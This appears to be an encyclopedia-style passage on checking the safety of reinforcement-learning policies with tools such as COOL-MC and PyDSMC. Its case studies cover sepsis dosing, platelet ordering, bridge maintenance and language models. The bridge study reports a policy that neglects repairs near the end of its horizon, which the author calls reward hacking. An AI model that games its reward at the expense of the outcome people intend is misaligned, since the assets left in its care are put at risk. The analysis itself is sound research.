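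PyDSMC's default settings handle rare events poorly. In a grid world with moving obstacles, the tool reported a collision probability of 0.0 with a confidence interval from 0.0 to 0.0, and it treated this value as settled after 1,000 runs. The default method calculates the interval's width from the variation in the sample, so a sample with no collisions gives an interval of zero width. Yet an agent that collides once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a collision.

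A user who measured only collisions could have stopped after 1,000 runs, but this experiment continued until the average reward settled at 249,000 runs, so the published zero rests on much more evidence. PyDSMC also offers sound methods, whose confidence level holds whatever the true probability is. One of these, the Clopper-Pearson interval, would extend from 0 to about 0.37% after 1,000 runs without a collision. Gros and colleagues recommend the sound methods for safety-critical uses, though these methods generally need more runs.

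COOL-MC has no such difficulty with rare events, and its queries can cover runs of unlimited length. A simulation has to stop, so it cannot directly establish that the Crazy Climber player is certain to collide eventually. Both abilities help in checking safety requirements, which often concern rare failures over long periods.

The advantage of sampling is that it can use the environment in which the agent trained. COOL-MC's James Bond game consists of a few pixels, whereas PyDSMC tested an agent on the Atari game Breakout itself. Running 10,000 episodes took more than ten and a half hours, so sampling can also be slow. A simulator may misrepresent the real world, but using it directly avoids the extra errors that a hand-written copy can introduce. For an agent trained in a complex simulator, an approximate answer about that simulator is usually more useful than an exact answer about a much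 simpler game.

An engineer with both a simulator and a PRISM model can test the model by sampling. The frozen lake policy should reach the frisbee with probability 0.82. If it succeeded in only 75% of 10,000 simulated runs without a time limit, the seven-point gap would reveal a mismatch between the model and the simulator, since the margin of error would be only about one point. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the model is correct, because the runs only test the parts of the model that this policy visits.

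## Later case studies in medicine, bridge maintenance and language models

The probability that COOL-MC computes measures how safe a policy is, but doesn't show which inputs and actions make it safe or unsafe. From 2024 on, Gross and Helge Spieker of Simula Research Laboratory in Norway added methods for identifying them. Most of these methods change one thing about the policy, rebuild the Markov chain and compare the new probability with the old one.

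### Changing the policy and checking again

Feature pruning cuts one input off from the network by setting every weight between that input and the first layer of neurons to zero. If the probability of failure then rises sharply, the policy's safety depends on that input. Gross and Spieker introduced the technique in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024).

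Setting an input's weights to zero has the same effect as always feeding the network a 0 for that input, so pruning is a special case of feature remapping. After the fuel input is pruned, a taxi's network acts as if the tank were always empty, rather than as if it had no fuel reading.

Labelling adds information to the states of the chain without changing the policy. A label can name the action that the policy picks in a state or the input that matters most there. To find that input, COOL-MC shuffles the values of one input at a time among the states and records how often the policy's action changes. The input with the most changes becomes the label. Users can put labels into PCTL queries and ask, for example, how likely a blood bank's policy is to order nothing on a Monday. *PCTL Model Checking for Temporal RL Policy Safety Explanations* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) presented this combination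 of labelling and PCTL queries.

In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) measure which neurons in the network tend to be active together in the states that matter for a safety property. These correlations suggest which neurons are important, but testing whether safety depends on them requires changing the network and checking it again.

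Action replacement was first used to repair policies. *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) trained a cleaning robot and searched its Markov chain for states in which the chosen action could lead directly to a violation. For each of these states, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo generated an explanation of the mistake and an alternative action. COOL-MC then checked the policy again with the proposed actions in place of the original ones.

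The language model's proposals lowered the robot's probability of running out of energy from 0.603 to 0.406, while taking the network's second choice in the same states raised it to 0.660. For three rarer errors, the second choice worked as well as the language model's proposals. A prompt with a description tailored to the energy problem lowered the probability of running out of energy to 0.265. Gross and Spieker judged about three quarters of the first 44 explanations for the energy problem to be correct.

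Later studies explore what-if questions by replacing one action with another wherever the policy picks it. Work from 2023 had already fed policies deliberately altered inputs and checked the result. Gross lists this among the tool's capabilities.

### Sepsis treatment

In February 2026, Gross applied these methods to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark that other researchers built from about 17,000 patient records. Nearly all of its 717 states represent groups of patients in similar condition, based on 47 measurements. At each step, the policy picks one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), giving 25 possible treatments.

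Storm first checked the full model. Under any policy, the probability of survival lies between 0.633 and 0.8751, so treatment decisions can change it by at most about 24 percentage points. At least 44% of patients in the model enter a state in the worst quarter of a standard organ-failure score, whatever the policy.

Gross's trained policy reached 0.8751, the best possible value, as expected from the way he trained it. Storm computed an optimal policy, and the network learned to imitate it. The network was then trained by reinforcement learning with a shield (a feature added to COOL-MC since 2022) that replaced every non-optimal action, so the agent experienced only optimal treatment during this phase. The result confirms that the network copied the solution correctly, but it does not show that reinforcement learning would have found a good treatment policy without help.

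Apart from the problem of larger models, Gross's main reason for training a network when Storm already provides a policy is that the network might cope with patients outside the model. Storm's policy is a table of state numbers, whereas the network reads the 47 measurements. In this study, the Markov chain under the trained policy kept all 717 of the model's states and 35,045 of its 112,821 transitions.

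The action labels show that, under the policy, about 22% of patients survive without ever receiving fluid or vasopressors, and 54% receive the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors at some point. Pruning and shuffling both identified the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours as the dominant input. It was the most important input in 93.4% of states.

Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This doesn't reduce performance in the model, where the policy is optimal. The policy could fail where past doses and the patient's condition are less closely linked, but Gross did not test it on other data. The 93.4% figure was also calculated by counting each state once, regardless of how many patients pass through it. Gross repeats the benchmark creators' warning against using the benchmark to guide medical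 practice.

### Platelet stocks

Gross's March 2026 study models a Dutch blood bank whose platelets expire after five days. The policy takes the day of the week and the stock of each age as input and orders between 0 and 30 batches on weekdays. The reward penalises a shortage five times as heavily as an expired batch.

The trained policy has a 2.9% chance of running out of stock within 200 steps and a 1.1% chance of filling the store completely, which Gross uses as a sign of potential waste. Each day takes two steps in the model, one for the order and one for the demand, so 200 steps are 100 days. An "until" query shows a 1.5% probability that stock falls from at least five batches to zero without a low-stock day in between, so about half of all stockouts would come without warning.

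Gross then replaced every order of 14 batches with an order of 6. The risk of a stockout fell from 2.90% to 2.87%, and the risk of a full store fell from 1.05% to 1.03%. He concludes that the policy orders 14 batches when the blood bank has plenty of stock. But the swap would also make little difference if the blood bank rarely enters the states where the policy orders 14 batches, regardless of how much stock it has then. These are 11.8% of the chain's states, which does not mean the blood bank is in them on 11.8% of days.

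Pruning the input for the freshest platelets raised the stockout risk more than elevenfold, to about 33%. This is surprising at first, because a network with no fresh stock in its input should order more. COOL-MC's fallback rule for unavailable actions may explain the increase, because it replaces an order too large for the store with no order. Gross does not report how often this happened.

### Bridge maintenance

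Also in March 2026, Gross modelled three bridges over 20 years, with a shared maintenance budget of 10 units every four years. Inspectors rate each bridge from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Each year, the policy chooses one of four options for each bridge: doing nothing, minor maintenance for 1 unit, major maintenance for 2 or replacement for 4.

The full model has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions. For the query about bridge failure, the trained policy's chain has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, less than 0.5% of the full model's transitions. Most of this reduction comes from removing the choice among up to 63 affordable combinations of actions. Building and checking the chain took 51 seconds.

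The probability that at least one bridge fails within 20 years is 3.55%, which means a failure in about one of every 28 such networks. Gross describes this as slightly above the optimum of 0, but a better policy could have prevented all of these failures.

Gross used feature remapping to test whether the policy neglects the bridges towards the end of the planning period. The bridges aged as before, but the policy always received a year between 16 and 19 as input. The failure probability rose to 7.5%.

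The reward explains this behaviour. Each year without a failure earns one point, minus a twelfth of a point for every unit spent, and a failure forfeits the points for all remaining years. Suppose skipping a 2-unit repair adds five percentage points to the risk of failure. Skipping it saves 0.17 points but loses about 0.5 points on average with ten years to go, so the repair is worthwhile then. The average loss falls to about 0.1 points with two years to go, so skipping the repair earns more. Gross calls this reward hacking, although the reward as written gives no value to a bridge's condition after year 20.

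Gross measured how much a small change in each input affected the network's output. The year and the position in the budget cycle had the most influence, followed by the condition of bridge 1. Bridge 1's condition had more influence than bridge 2's even in states where bridge 2 was in poor condition and the others were sound. When bridge 3 was the worst, its condition ranked only sixth among the seven inputs.

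Yet when Gross reduced bridge 1's ten ratings to three, the failure probability barely changed, from 3.547% to 3.542%. The two findings are compatible because the network may react strongly to the difference between a good and a poor bridge, which three ratings preserve, while the difference between an 8 and a 9 has little effect on failures. Under this policy, inspectors would not need to rate bridge 1 precisely, provided they put it in the right group.

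The policy has only about a one-in-a-million chance of ever using up its budget, which Gross interprets as cautious spending. The fallback rule could again also explain the result. If the network picks a combination that exceeds the remaining budget, COOL-MC replaces it with doing nothing, and the money stays in the budget. The most common choice in the chain costs 4 units, while the budget allows an average of 2.5 a year.

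Gross took the deterioration rates for the middle ratings from an earlier study of bridge cables and constructed the rest himself, so he advises caution with the absolute figures. The tendency to cut maintenance near the end depends less on the exact rates because it follows from the reward.

### Language models as policies

COOL-MC treats a policy as a black box, so the policy can also be a language model. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) turned each state into a short prompt that described the task and asked for the next action. A parser converted the answer into an action, and COOL-MC built the chain as usual. The prompts included the current state but no earlier ones, which kept the policy memoryless.

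Language models normally draw their words at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The researchers fixed the random seed to prevent this. Each result therefore applies to one combination of model, prompt, parser and seed, and changing any of them creates a different policy.

They tested five small models that run on an ordinary computer. The table gives the probability of failure, with a trained network for comparison.

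| Policy | Taxi: run out of fuel | Frozen lake: fall in | Stock market: go bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The language models were riskier than the trained network in 8 of the 14 completed tests, and some of their good results are misleading. Mistral never falls into the water on the frozen lake, but it never reaches the frisbee either. Its chain has 4 states and 10 transitions, which fits only the policy of always moving up. The two taxis that never run out of fuel have chains of 6 and 11 states, too few to complete two jobs. The only goal in their prompts was to avoid running out of fuel, with no mention of passengers.

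DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was also slow. It needed 15,276 seconds for the 17 states of the frozen lake, or about 15 minutes per state. The trained network took less than a second for the whole check.

### Language models that write the network

In November 2026, Gross avoided this delay by having language models write the policy network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each received the PRISM model, the property and the shape of a small network, and wrote out all its weights. COOL-MC then had to query only the finished network.

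This is possible because simple rules translate directly into weights. A common type of neuron outputs relu(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a whole-number fuel level f, two such neurons can test whether the taxi has at least 4 units:

relu(f − 3) − relu(f − 4)

The result is 0 for a fuel level of 3 and 1 for levels of 4 and 7. Additional neurons can combine several tests into a rule such as "if fuel is low and the taxi is at the station, refuel".

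After writing the network, the language model could correct it using two kinds of feedback. It first received states in which, according to Storm, the network's action was not optimal. COOL-MC then checked the network, and if the network violated the property, the language model received the computed probability and examples of the network's decisions.

Gross ran each language model three times on the frozen lake, the taxi and the stock market. All 18 networks reached the optimal probability before any correction. On the lake, their success rate was 0.822, whereas most of the small models of 2025 had nearly always fallen in. The two results are not directly comparable, because the newer models received the complete PRISM model and could plan the whole policy at once. The PRISM models are also public, so Gross cannot rule out that they were in the language models' training data.

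He then gave the six taxi networks a third job without changing them. Four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The original check ended with the second job, so it did not detect these two failures.

A stricter requirement was that the taxi complete two jobs and never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel before finishing them. DeepSeek's first network met this requirement with probability 1, although it picked an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. Correcting its mistakes raised that share to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. DeepSeek repaired the network after one round of feedback from the model checker, and the probability returned to 1.

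The two measures can differ this much because accuracy counts every state equally, including those the taxi never visits. The first network's mistakes were in states where they did not affect the probability. For the second network, one wrong action in a state that every run passes through would have been enough to reduce the probability to 0.

All six runs with the fuel requirement ended with a network that met it. But feedback from the model checker repaired a network in only one of the 24 runs, so the study provides little evidence of how well such repairs work on harder problems.
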